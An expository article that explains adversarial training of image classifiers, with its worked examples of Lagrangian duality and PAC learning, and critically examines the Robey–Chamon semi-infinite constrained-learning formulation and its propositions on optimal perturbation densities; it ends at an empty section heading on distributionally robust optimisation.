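# Adversarial training as semi-infinite constrained learning

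## Adversarial training, its two difficulties, and the duality needed to restate it

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph of a cat, and returns a label, such as "cat". Ordinary training adjusts the classifier until it does well on a set of labelled examples. Before each adjustment, adversarial training searches for the small change to each example that most worsens the classifier's performance, then uses the changed examples to make the adjustment.

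From 2020 on, researchers centred on the University of Pennsylvania rewrote this procedure as an optimisation problem with constraints. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) gave the version for adversarial training. A semi-infinite program is an optimisation problem with infinitely many constraints (and, in the strict sense, finitely many variables). Here, each change an attacker could make has its own constraint. The rewriting draws on two older theories, Lagrangian duality and PAC learning.

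### Adversarial examples and the worst-case objective

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took networks that classified images well and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They always found one, and it was always hard to see. Random changes are far less harmful. On handwritten digits, a network still classified about half the images correctly after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable, while tailored changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

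Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation of why small changes to an input can fool a classifier. Suppose a classifier scores an input by a weighted sum of its $n$ coordinates, with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$, matching the sign of its weight, raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. An image has thousands of pixels, so the total shift can be large even when each pixel changes only slightly. Random noise mostly cancels in the same sum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on clean and attacked digits in equal parts, and its error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits.

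Some notation makes the goal exact. Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights, $f_\theta(x)$ for its output on input $x$, and $\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the true label $y$. The average of this loss over unperturbed data is the clean loss. The perturbation set $\Delta$ contains the changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make, usually all those below a fixed size $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual rule lets each colour value move by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. The robust loss is the average, over data points, of the largest loss any allowed change can cause, and adversarial training tries to make it small:

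$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this min-max objective central to the subject in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, though they trace its form back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. The objective is appealing because its inner maximum covers every allowed attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. If the robust loss is close to zero, no allowed attack can raise the loss much.

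To approximate the inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\Delta\Big[\delta+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_\delta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta \ell$ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and every pixel moves by the step size $\eta$. The projection $\Pi_\Delta$ then moves the result to the nearest point in the perturbation set. If the limit is 8, the step is 2 and a pixel's perturbation is already +7, an upward step takes it to +9 and the projection returns it to +8. The method is called "descent" even though its steps raise the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran seven such steps per image on CIFAR-10, from a random start, and then updated $\theta$ as in ordinary training, using the perturbed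 images.

Danskin's theorem justifies that update if the loss is smooth and the maximiser is exact. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ at that maximiser then gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for these networks. They relied instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

### An inner search without a guarantee

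One of the two difficulties Robey and colleagues start from is computing the inner maximum. If the loss were concave in $\delta$, repeated gradient steps of a suitable size would reach the maximum. For a neural network, the loss has many local maxima, and the one PGD climbs toward depends on where it starts. Any $\delta$ it finds gives only a lower bound on the true maximum. Training therefore minimizes a number that may be well below the robust loss, so a low value doesn't guarantee a low loss under every allowed attack.

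To see how serious this is, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points on single images and compared the final losses. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient methods rarely miss a higher loss that other gradient methods would find, though Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated, much higher peaks could still exist. More search does sometimes matter, since the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network fell from 50.0% under seven PGD steps to 45.8% under twenty.

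Robey and colleagues add a reason why the inner problem may be harder than the outer one. Fitting a network's weights is also a non-convex problem, but it usually goes well, and theorists connect this with the large number of weights. The search for a perturbation has far fewer variables, only 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. In a later dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) points out that researchers also measure robustness with variants of PGD, so doubts about the search also apply to the reported accuracies.

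### The cost in clean accuracy

The other difficulty is that adversarial training makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. The CIFAR-10 architecture of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Nearly a decade of work has reduced this loss without removing it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with normally trained ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked images correctly, while the best normally trained model reaches 99.5% on clean images. Part of that gap reflects differences in architecture. For the 41 CIFAR-10 models under the usual attack limit where Bunzel could match the architecture exactly, clean accuracy was on average 7.92 percentage points lower than with normal training.

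Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, constructed a case where robustness to attack requires giving up accuracy on clean inputs. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into strips of width $\varepsilon$ with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker who can move any input by $\varepsilon$ can always push it into a neighbouring strip, so the error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has an error of 50% with or without an attack, and no classifier does better under attack.

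The example depends on labels that change within the attacker's reach. If the classes lay more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, some classifier would make no errors of either kind. The example therefore proves a conflict for certain data but doesn't show whether one exists for photographs. Researchers still disagree about the trade-off. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites an influential explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, that networks rely on features that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can flip. *Robust Alignment* (2026) calls the trade-off one of the main flaws of adversarial training, and also lists theoretical work that gives reasons to doubt it is inherent.

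The usual remedy adds the two aims together with a fixed weight. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with their equal parts. The best-known later version is TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed. It rests on a simple decomposition. An attacker can cause an error on an input in two situations: the classifier already gets the input wrong, or it gets it right but the input lies within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary between classes. The error under attack is the sum of the two rates. TRADES has one term for each, and in the form that *SORA* (2026) gives, the objective is

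$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The second term therefore penalises any change in the network's output under attack, without using the true label. PGD does the inner search here too. It starts from a small random perturbation because the divergence is at its minimum at $\delta=0$, so the gradient there is zero.

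The result then depends on $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with different values of it and measured their accuracy, in per cent, on clean images and under PGD. MNIST is the standard set of handwritten digits.

| Weight β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 99.41 | 91.09 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 94.75 |
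| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 99.29 | 95.45 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 99.16 | 95.65 |

Raising the weight $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by almost ten points on CIFAR-10, where the usual choice is $\beta=6$, and by a quarter of a point on MNIST. The weight alone is therefore a poor guide to clean accuracy, and someone who needs 85% on a new task has to train several networks and check which one qualifies. Robey and colleagues object to fixed weights for this reason, and also because standard learning theory gives guarantees for the weighted sum but not for each of its parts. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) add, in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, that for neural networks, minimising a weighted sum may produce a model that breaks the requirement, or one that meets it but performs badly.

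The alternative is to set a limit $\rho$ and minimize the robust loss over models whose clean loss is at most $\rho$. This limit has a meaning on any task, but the problem is now constrained, and gradient descent does not by itself enforce constraints.

### Lagrangian duality on a small problem

Duality turns a constrained problem into a family of unconstrained ones. Take the problem of minimising $\theta^2$ subject to $\theta\ge 1$, where $\theta$ is for the moment a single number. The answer is plainly $\theta=1$, with value 1. To reach it by duality, write the constraint as $1-\theta\le 0$, attach to it a weight $\nu\ge 0$, the multiplier, and form the Lagrangian

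$$L(\theta,\nu)=\theta^2+\nu(1-\theta).$$

Now drop the constraint and minimise $L$ over all $\theta$ for a fixed $\nu$. The minimum lies at $\theta=\nu/2$ and equals

$$g(\nu)=\nu-\tfrac{\nu^2}{4}.$$

This number never exceeds the value of the original problem. For any $\theta$ that meets the constraint, the added term $\nu(1-\theta)$ is zero or negative, so $L(\theta,\nu)\le\theta^2$, and minimising over a larger set of $\theta$ can only lower the result. Every multiplier therefore gives a lower bound: $\nu=1$ gives 3/4, $\nu=2$ gives 1, and $\nu=3$ gives 3/4 again. The dual problem is to find the largest of these bounds, which here is 1, at $\nu=2$. The duality gap is the difference between the value of the original problem and this largest bound. Here the gap is zero, and the minimiser $\theta=\nu/2=1$ also solves the original problem.

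The multiplier can be found iteratively. At any $\nu$, the slope of $g$ is $1-\theta$ with $\theta=\nu/2$, which is the amount by which the current $\theta$ violates the constraint. So one can start at $\nu=0$, minimise $L$ over $\theta$, raise $\nu$ in proportion to the violation, and repeat. With a step size of 1, the multiplier goes through 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 towards 2. If it started above 2, the constraint would hold with slack and the same update would lower $\nu$.

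The multiplier also measures how quickly the best value falls as the constraint is loosened. Loosening the constraint to $\theta\ge 0.9$ lowers the best value from 1 to 0.81. This drop of 0.19 is close to the multiplier times the change in the constraint, $2\times0.1=0.2$, and the two agree more closely for smaller changes. In the robust-learning problem, the Lagrangian is the robust loss plus $\nu$ times the excess of the clean loss over $\rho$. This is a weighted sum, broadly like the usual remedy, but the limit $\rho$ determines the weight. The multiplier $\nu$ then measures how much the robust loss would fall if slightly more clean loss were allowed.

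The gap closes for convex problems, where the objective and constraints are bowl-shaped, if some point is strictly feasible, meaning that it meets every constraint with some slack $\xi$. This is Slater's condition. In the example, $\theta=1.5$ is strictly feasible, with $\xi=0.5$. Such a point also limits how large the optimal multiplier can be. Since $g(\nu)\le L(1.5,\nu)=2.25-0.5\nu$ and the best bound equals 1, the optimal multiplier is at most $(2.25-1)/0.5=2.5$. This limit is weaker when there is less slack, and with no slack an optimal multiplier may not exist. For example, if we minimise $\theta$ subject to $\theta^2\le 0$, only $\theta=0$ is feasible, and the bounds $-1/(4\nu)$ approach the true value of 0 as $\nu$ grows but never reach it.

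Without convexity, strict feasibility does not guarantee a zero duality gap. Suppose $\theta$ can only be 0, 1 or 2, with objective values 0, 3 and 4, and the constraint is $\theta\ge1$. The best feasible choice is $\theta=1$, with objective value 3. The Lagrangian takes the values $\nu$, 3 and $4-\nu$ at the three points, and the smallest of these is never more than 2, so the gap is 1. No multiplier makes $\theta=1$ the minimizer of the Lagrangian. Small multipliers give $\theta=0$, which violates the constraint, and large ones give $\theta=2$, which has a higher objective value than necessary. Chamon and Ribeiro's objection to fixed weights is this situation on a larger scale, and it applies equally to adaptive weights. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) points out that a procedure that works on the dual then solves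 a problem with a different value from the intended one, and that its multipliers certify nothing about any particular model. The loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its weights, so the approach needs another argument that the gap is small.

### Learning from a sample

The clean loss and the robust loss are averages over every input the classifier might receive, and nobody can compute them. Almost all machine learning therefore uses empirical risk minimisation, which replaces the true average with the average over a sample and picks the model that minimises it.

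Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard account of when this succeeds. A class of models is PAC learnable if there is a procedure that, for any tolerance and failure probability $p$, needs only a finite number of examples to return a model whose true loss is within the tolerance of the best in the class, with probability at least $1-p$. The number of examples may depend on the tolerance and $p$, but not on the distribution of the data. "Approximately" refers to the tolerance, and "probably" to the chance of an unrepresentative sample.

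For a single model fixed in advance, the law of large numbers brings the sample average of the loss close to the true average. Training needs a stronger guarantee, because the chosen model is the one that did best on the sample, possibly by luck. That guarantee is uniform convergence, which means that with probability at least $1-p$, the sample average lies within $\zeta$ of the true average for all models in the class at once. The chosen model's true loss is then at most its sample loss plus $\zeta$. Its sample loss is no larger than that of the model with the lowest true loss, and that model's sample loss exceeds its true loss by at most $\zeta$. The chosen model's true loss is therefore within $2\zeta$ of the lowest in the class.

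How small $\zeta$ can be depends on how rich the class is. With 1,000 candidate models, losses between 0 and 1, 10,000 examples and $p=0.05$, a standard inequality gives $\zeta\approx0.023$. Infinite classes need another measure of size, and *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the two common ones. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples on which the class can produce every pattern of correct and incorrect predictions. The Rademacher complexity measures how well, on average, the class can match its losses to random plus and minus signs. In the bound that Chamon and Ribeiro use, the number of examples grows as $(d+\log(1/p))/\zeta^2$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, so halving $\zeta$ takes four times as many examples. In 2021, Robey and colleagues still listed the number of examples needed for the robust loss as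 an open question.

This narrows their objection to weighted sums. If uniform convergence holds for the clean loss on its own, a model's clean loss on a large sample is a reliable estimate of its true clean loss, whatever objective produced the model. The remaining problem is that choosing a fixed weight doesn't specify what level the clean loss will reach.

### The papers

Luiz Chamon and Alejandro Ribeiro, both then at the University of Pennsylvania, began the series in 2020 by extending the PAC definition to problems with constraints, which they called PACC learning. Their duality results assumed convex losses. In 2021 Chamon, by then at Berkeley, removed that assumption with Santiago Paternain (Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute), Miguel Calvo-Fullana (MIT) and Ribeiro (still at Pennsylvania).

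Later that year, Chamon and Ribeiro applied this work to adversarial training with Alexander Robey, George Pappas and Hamed Hassani, all three at Pennsylvania. Their paper introduced the semi-infinite formulation and an algorithm, DALE, which they reported to exceed both 85% clean accuracy and 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Robey's dissertation, dated 2024 and public since September 2025, revisits the paper in its first chapter. According to the dissertation, Robey and Chamon worked out the formulation and proofs together, and Robey alone ran the experiments. In the 2021 paper, they wrote that the algorithm "outperforms" the best earlier methods, while in the dissertation Robey claims only that it performs similarly to them and better in some cases.

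## Replacing the worst perturbation by a distribution of perturbations

The 2021 paper deals with the inner search before clean accuracy, starting with plain adversarial training and no limit on the clean loss. Robey and colleagues replace the maximum in the objective with a set of constraints. They then take the dual of the new problem, in which the multipliers are probabilities.

### A maximum as a list of constraints

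The largest of several numbers is also the smallest number that none of them exceeds. Suppose an attacker can change an image in only three ways, with losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. We can find the largest loss, 0.9, either by comparing the three losses or by minimising a number $t$ subject to $0.2\le t$, $0.9\le t$ and $0.5\le t$.

A real attacker has a continuum of changes, so the bound must hold for every $\delta$ in the perturbation set $\Delta$. Each data point has its own worst case, so $t$ becomes a function $t(x,y)$. Robust training then reads

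$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[t(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\le t(x,y)\ \text{ for almost every }(x,\delta,y).$$

At the optimum, $t(x,y)$ equals the largest loss at that data point, because a lower value would break a constraint and a higher one would needlessly raise the average. "Almost every" allows exceptions on sets of zero volume. For a continuous loss and a perturbation set such as a ball or a cube, these exceptions don't change the largest loss.

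This is the semi-infinite program of the paper's title. On a training set of $N$ images, it has finitely many variables (the weights and $N$ bounds) and infinitely many constraints. Over the whole data distribution, the bounds become a function $t$, so the name "semi-infinite" is slightly inexact.

This reformulation replaces the maximum in the objective with infinitely many constraints, but its dual is easy to work out because the objective and the constraints are both linear in $t$.

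### The multipliers are probabilities

With three possible changes, attach a multiplier to each constraint and collect the terms in $t$:

$$L=t+\lambda_1(0.2-t)+\lambda_2(0.9-t)+\lambda_3(0.5-t)=t\,(1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2-\lambda_3)+0.2\lambda_1+0.9\lambda_2+0.5\lambda_3.$$

The dual first minimises $L$ over $t$, which may be any number. If the multipliers don't sum to 1, a very large or very negative $t$ drives $L$ to minus infinity, which is useless as a lower bound. Useful multipliers therefore sum to 1. They are also non-negative, so they form a probability distribution over the attacker's changes, and $L$ reduces to the average loss under that distribution. Maximising this average puts all the probability on the second change and gives 0.9 again.

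The general derivation follows the same steps. Let $\pi(x,y)$ be the density of the data and $\bar\lambda(x,\delta,y)\ge 0$ the multiplier of the constraint for $\delta$ at the data point $(x,y)$. The Lagrangian is

$$L=\int t(x,y)\Big[\pi(x,y)-\int_\Delta\bar\lambda(x,\delta,y)\,d\delta\Big]dx\,dy+\int\bar\lambda(x,\delta,y)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\,dx\,d\delta\,dy.$$

Since $t$ is again free, the square bracket has to be zero, so the multipliers at each data point integrate to $\pi(x,y)$. Dividing by $\pi(x,y)$ gives

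$$\lambda(\delta\mid x,y)=\frac{\bar\lambda(x,\delta,y)}{\pi(x,y)},$$

which is non-negative and integrates to 1 over $\Delta$. This is a conditional probability density: for each data point, it assigns probabilities to the perturbations of that point. Proposition 3.1 of the paper concludes that robust training is the same problem as

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\lambda(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\big]\Big].$$

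The proposition assumes that the loss belongs to a space $L^a$ with $1<a<\infty$, meaning that the $a$-th power of the loss has a finite average. The density $\lambda$ ranges over the matching space $L^b$, where $1/a+1/b=1$. This assumption adds no restriction, because the paper already takes the loss to lie between 0 and a constant $B$, and a bounded loss belongs to all these spaces.

The weights $\theta$ stay fixed throughout this argument, and the duality involves only $t$ and $\lambda$. The non-convexity of the loss in $\theta$ therefore does not affect this step, although it can cause a duality gap when $\theta$ is constrained.

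Robey and colleagues justify the absence of a gap by the linearity in $t$. Linearity alone isn't enough, because linear problems with infinitely many constraints can have gaps, but the claim can be checked directly. An average never exceeds a maximum, so the average loss under any density $\lambda$ is at most the loss at the worst perturbation. In the other direction, if the loss is continuous and the perturbations range over a ball or a cube, the perturbations whose loss is within some small $s$ of the maximum form a set of positive volume. The uniform density on this set has an average loss within $s$ of the maximum, so densities can come arbitrarily close to the robust loss. By writing "max", the paper also assumes that some density attains the robust loss, which this argument doesn't show.

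### What the linear form gains

The average loss under $\lambda$ is a linear function of $\lambda$. For example, the average loss under an equal mixture of two distributions is the mean of their average losses. This holds for any network, however irregular its loss, because the network only determines the coefficients of the linear function. Since the densities also form a convex set, any local maximum of the average loss over them is a global maximum.

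Suppose the loss on an image, as a function of the perturbation, has one peak of height 0.6 and another, far away, of height 0.9. PGD can get stuck at the lower peak. Now suppose a distribution of perturbations has nearly all its probability at the lower peak. Moving 1% of the probability from there to the higher peak raises the average loss by 0.003, and moving more raises it further. The average loss doesn't fall along the way, because probability can move to the higher peak without passing through the perturbations in between.

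The higher peak is still hard to find in the linear form, because there are too many coefficients to list. Even a grid with only two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has about $10^{925}$ points. The linear form is therefore much easier to analyse than to solve directly. In practice, it could allow one to draw perturbations at random from a good distribution instead of searching for a single best one, but this requires knowing what a good distribution looks like.

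### The closed form

Proposition 3.2 gives a formula for it in the case $a=b=2$. The proof begins by treating each data point separately. The choice of $\lambda$ at one data point doesn't restrict the choice at another, so maximising the average over data is the same as averaging the separate maxima. (A theorem from Rockafellar and Wets's textbook *Variational Analysis* makes this exchange rigorous.) For one data point, write $\ell(\delta)$ for the loss under perturbation $\delta$. The proof then solves

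$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \int_\Delta\lambda(\delta)\,\ell(\delta)\,d\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta)\,d\delta=1,\qquad\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta)^2\,d\delta\le c.$$

The last constraint is new. The integral of $\lambda^2$, the squared norm of the density, measures how concentrated the density is. It is smallest for the uniform density, where it equals one divided by the volume of $\Delta$, and grows without limit as the density narrows towards a point.

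Attach a multiplier $\tau$ to the requirement that $\lambda$ integrates to 1, and a multiplier $\gamma/2$ to the bound on the squared norm. The part of the Lagrangian that depends on $\lambda$ is

$$\int_\Delta\Big[\lambda(\delta)\big(\ell(\delta)-\tau\big)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lambda(\delta)^2\Big]d\delta.$$

One can maximise the integrand at each $\delta$ on its own, and there it is a downward parabola in the single number $\lambda(\delta)$. Its peak lies where $\ell(\delta)-\tau=\gamma\lambda(\delta)$. If that would make $\lambda(\delta)$ negative, the best allowed value is zero. Hence

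$$\lambda^\star(\delta)=\frac{[\ell(\delta)-\tau]_+}{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\int_\Delta[\ell(\delta)-\tau]_+\,d\delta,$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. (The paper writes $\mu$ for $\tau$, and its proof has $2\gamma$ where the proposition has $\gamma$.) The formula discards every perturbation whose loss is below the threshold $\tau$. Above the threshold, probability grows in proportion to the excess loss. The scale $\gamma$ follows from $\tau$, so a single free number remains, and the bound $c$ determines it.

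When $\tau=0$, the density is proportional to the loss. Robey and colleagues call this the "over-smoothed" case and base their sampler on it. As $\gamma$ shrinks to zero, $\tau$ rises to the maximum loss and the density concentrates around the worst perturbation. In the limit, the distribution is a point mass, with all its probability on that perturbation.

### A triangular example

A one-dimensional example shows what the formula does. Let $\Delta=[-1,1]$ and let the loss be $\ell(\delta)=1-|\delta|$, a tent with its peak of height 1 at $\delta=0$. Choose a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and put $w=1-\tau$. The excess over the threshold is $w-|\delta|$ for $|\delta|<w$ and zero elsewhere, and its integral is $w^2$. So $\gamma=w^2$ and

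$$\lambda^\star(\delta)=\frac{[\,w-|\delta|\,]_+}{w^2},$$

a triangle of half-width $w$ and height $1/w$. Under this density the average of $|\delta|$ is $w/3$, so the expected loss is $1-w/3$. The squared norm is $2/(3w)$.

| Density | Threshold τ | Scale γ | Squared norm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | none | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Triangle, w = 1 (proportional to the loss) | 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
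| Triangle, w = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.333 | 0.833 |
| Triangle, w = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 6.667 | 0.967 |
| Triangle, w = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 66.67 | 0.997 |

The true worst-case loss is 1, and no density in the table has an expected loss that high. The triangles' expected loss approaches 1 as $w$ shrinks but stays below it for every positive $w$. When the squared norm is bounded by $c \ge 2/3$, the best expected loss is $1-2/(9c)$. Its slope in $c$ is $2/(9c^2) = w^2/2 = \gamma/2$, which is the multiplier of the bound, as expected. When $\gamma$ is small, allowing more concentration would therefore raise the expected loss only slightly.

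The algorithm builds on the density proportional to the loss. If the loss has mean $m$ and variance $v$ under uniform noise, its expected value under this density is $m+v/m$. In the example, $m=1/2$ and $v=1/12$, which gives the 2/3 in the table. So this density improves on uniform noise only to the extent that the loss varies under uniform noise.

In many dimensions, even exact draws from the density proportional to the loss could, on some loss surfaces, amount to little more than random noise. The tent extends to $n$ coordinates, each between $-1$ and 1, if the loss is one minus the largest $|\delta_i|$. The maximum is still 1, but the expected loss is $1/(n+1)$ under uniform noise and $2/(n+2)$ under the density proportional to the loss. With the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, these are about 0.0003 and 0.0007, because almost all the volume of the cube lies near its surface, where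 the loss is close to zero. A real network's loss doesn't have the shape of a single tent, so the figures don't carry over, but they fit the old observation that random changes to an image do far less harm than tailored ones.

### Does an optimal density exist?

Robey and colleagues conclude from Proposition 3.1 that the optimal distribution must be "non-atomic", meaning that no single perturbation has positive probability. This is because $\lambda$ ranges over a set of densities, and point masses are not densities. They add that the proposition shows that finding worst-case perturbations is "not essential" for solving the robust training problem, though it doesn't itself find them.

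The tent is a counterexample to the first claim as stated. Its loss is below 1 everywhere except at $\delta=0$, and a density gives a single point zero probability, so every density has an expected loss below 1. The expected loss can get arbitrarily close to 1, so 1 is the supremum (the least upper bound), but no density attains it. The maximisation in Proposition 3.1 therefore has no solution here, and so no non-atomic one. The same happens whenever the set of worst perturbations has zero volume, for example when it is an isolated point.

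The difficulty arises in the proof of Proposition 3.2, which takes a maximiser $\lambda^\star$ of the original problem, notes that its squared norm is finite, and adds the bound $c$ as a constraint that $\lambda^\star$ already satisfies. If no maximiser exists, this step fails, and adding the bound changes the problem. For the tent, it lowers the best value from 1 to $1-2/(9c)$. With the bound, a best density exists for every finite $c$ that the uniform density satisfies, and the closed form describes it when $c$ limits the concentration, but this density solves a smoothed problem rather than the original one.

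If the loss equals its maximum on a region of positive volume, the uniform density on that region attains the maximum. The closed form with $\gamma>0$ still doesn't, because it also gives some probability to nearby perturbations with lower loss. For a continuous loss on a ball or a cube, the closed form solves the original problem only if the loss is constant.

The absence of point masses also has little to do with adversarial training itself. It comes from the choice of space for the constraints. In the version with three possible changes, the optimal multipliers put all their weight on the worst one. The same happens with a continuum of perturbations if one sets up the constraints in the space of continuous functions instead of $L^a$, because the multipliers can then be any probability distribution, and a point mass at the worst perturbation is optimal. Robey and colleagues remark that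 the spaces for $a=1$ and $a=\infty$ contain no point masses either, but excluding point masses from a space doesn't add a better candidate to it.

The equality between the robust loss and the maximum expected loss over densities still holds if "maximum" is replaced by "supremum". The second claim, that worst cases need not be found, holds only in a much weaker form, because one still has to find perturbations close to the worst case, which was already the difficulty with PGD. Suppose the expected loss under some density is $s$ below the robust loss. Then perturbations whose own loss is at least $10s$ below it can have total probability at most a tenth, since otherwise the average shortfall would exceed $s$. A density whose expected loss is close to the robust loss must therefore produce nearly worst perturbations nearly all the time.

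An approximation to the robust loss can be good enough for training. The objective with the bound $c$ held fixed, which I call the smoothed loss, never exceeds the robust loss. If the gap between the two is at most $s$ for every network in the class, then the network with the lowest smoothed loss has a robust loss within $s$ of the best possible. The gap has to be small for every network that training might produce, because training selects for a low smoothed loss, and a network can have that while its robust loss is high. Robey and colleagues give no such bound, and the tent in 3,072 dimensions suggests that the gap could be large for the density proportional to the loss.

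The paper says that its results apply to arbitrary perturbation sets $\Delta$, but the derivation measures perturbations by volume, so the results also need a condition on $\Delta$. Suppose an attacker may alter at most ten pixels, by any amount. The allowed changes form thin slices of the space of images, with zero total volume, just as lines drawn on a page have no area. No density on such a set integrates to 1, and a constraint that must hold only for "almost every" $\delta$ is then satisfied trivially. Measuring size within the slices easily fixes this, but the paper needs to state it.

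Robey's dissertation keeps both propositions and their proofs. It drops the sentence saying that worst cases need not be found, but still says that a point mass "is in fact not necessary" and that $\lambda^\star$ is non-atomic. The caption of a new figure contrasting the two inner problems says that one can recover the maximum with a non-atomic $\lambda^\star$, which the tent rules out. The dissertation also gives the limiting distribution for $\gamma\to0$ as a function equal to 1 at a worst perturbation and 0 elsewhere. This is the point mass if the function gives the probability of each point, but as a density it integrates to zero when the worst perturbation is isolated, so the limit is not a density.

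Later papers from the same line of work are more careful. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2022) writes the result with a supremum, though it still refers to the supremum's solution. To get a distribution to sample from, it adds a penalty on the squared norm of the density to make the density smooth, and notes that the expected loss under this density may be lower than the worst-case loss. The penalty is printed with a plus sign, which would reward concentration in a maximisation; the closed form requires a minus sign. *Solving Differential Equations with Constrained Learning* (Moro and Chamon, 2024) also uses a supremum, taken over distributions with a square-integrable density, and equates it with the worst-case loss when the loss is square-integrable.

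### Noise training and data augmentation as a fixed λ

Suppose one skips the maximisation over $\lambda$ and picks a distribution in advance. The objective becomes an average over random perturbations. If $\lambda$ is a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, for instance, training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\big]\Big],$$

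which is ordinary training on noisy copies of the data. This is a form of data augmentation, the practice of enlarging a training set with altered versions of its examples. Robey and colleagues fit other kinds into the same template. Cutout blanks out a random patch of each image, and CutMix replaces a patch with other content. A generative network can also produce the perturbations from random numbers.

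The template explains why training with random noise protects poorly against an attacker. For any fixed $\lambda$ on $\Delta$, the objective is a lower bound on the robust loss, but the bound can be loose. On the tent, uniform noise gives an average loss of 0.5, while the worst case is 1. The perturbations that most increase the network's loss also change during training, while a fixed $\lambda$ keeps sampling from the same distribution. The optimal density of the smoothed problem adapts because it depends on the network and the data point. Robey and colleagues infer from the closed form that this density is neither Gaussian nor the same in all directions. This is right for a loss that rises faster in some directions than in others, as a network's loss does, but a fully symmetric loss would give a symmetric density.

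Data augmentation usually has a different purpose, which Hounie and colleagues describe as estimating the average loss better when the sample doesn't represent the data well. Each training example then stands for many similar ones. For that purpose, a distribution concentrated on the worst case would be a poor choice, and any badly chosen distribution biases the result. The evidence that Robey and colleagues cite for Gaussian noise concerns accuracy on new data and on accidentally corrupted images, neither of which involves an attacker.

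Several of these examples also fall outside the set of densities in Proposition 3.1. A Gaussian gives some probability to perturbations of any size, so one would have to cut it off at the edge of $\Delta$. For a given image, Cutout chooses among finitely many patch positions, so its distribution is atomic. A generative network with few random inputs produces perturbations on a surface of zero volume. To include all of these examples, $\lambda$ has to range over every probability distribution on $\Delta$, including atomic ones. The proposition then holds with a true maximum if the loss is continuous and $\Delta$ is closed and bounded, but a point mass at the worst perturbation attains that maximum.

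### The link to distributionally robust optimisation

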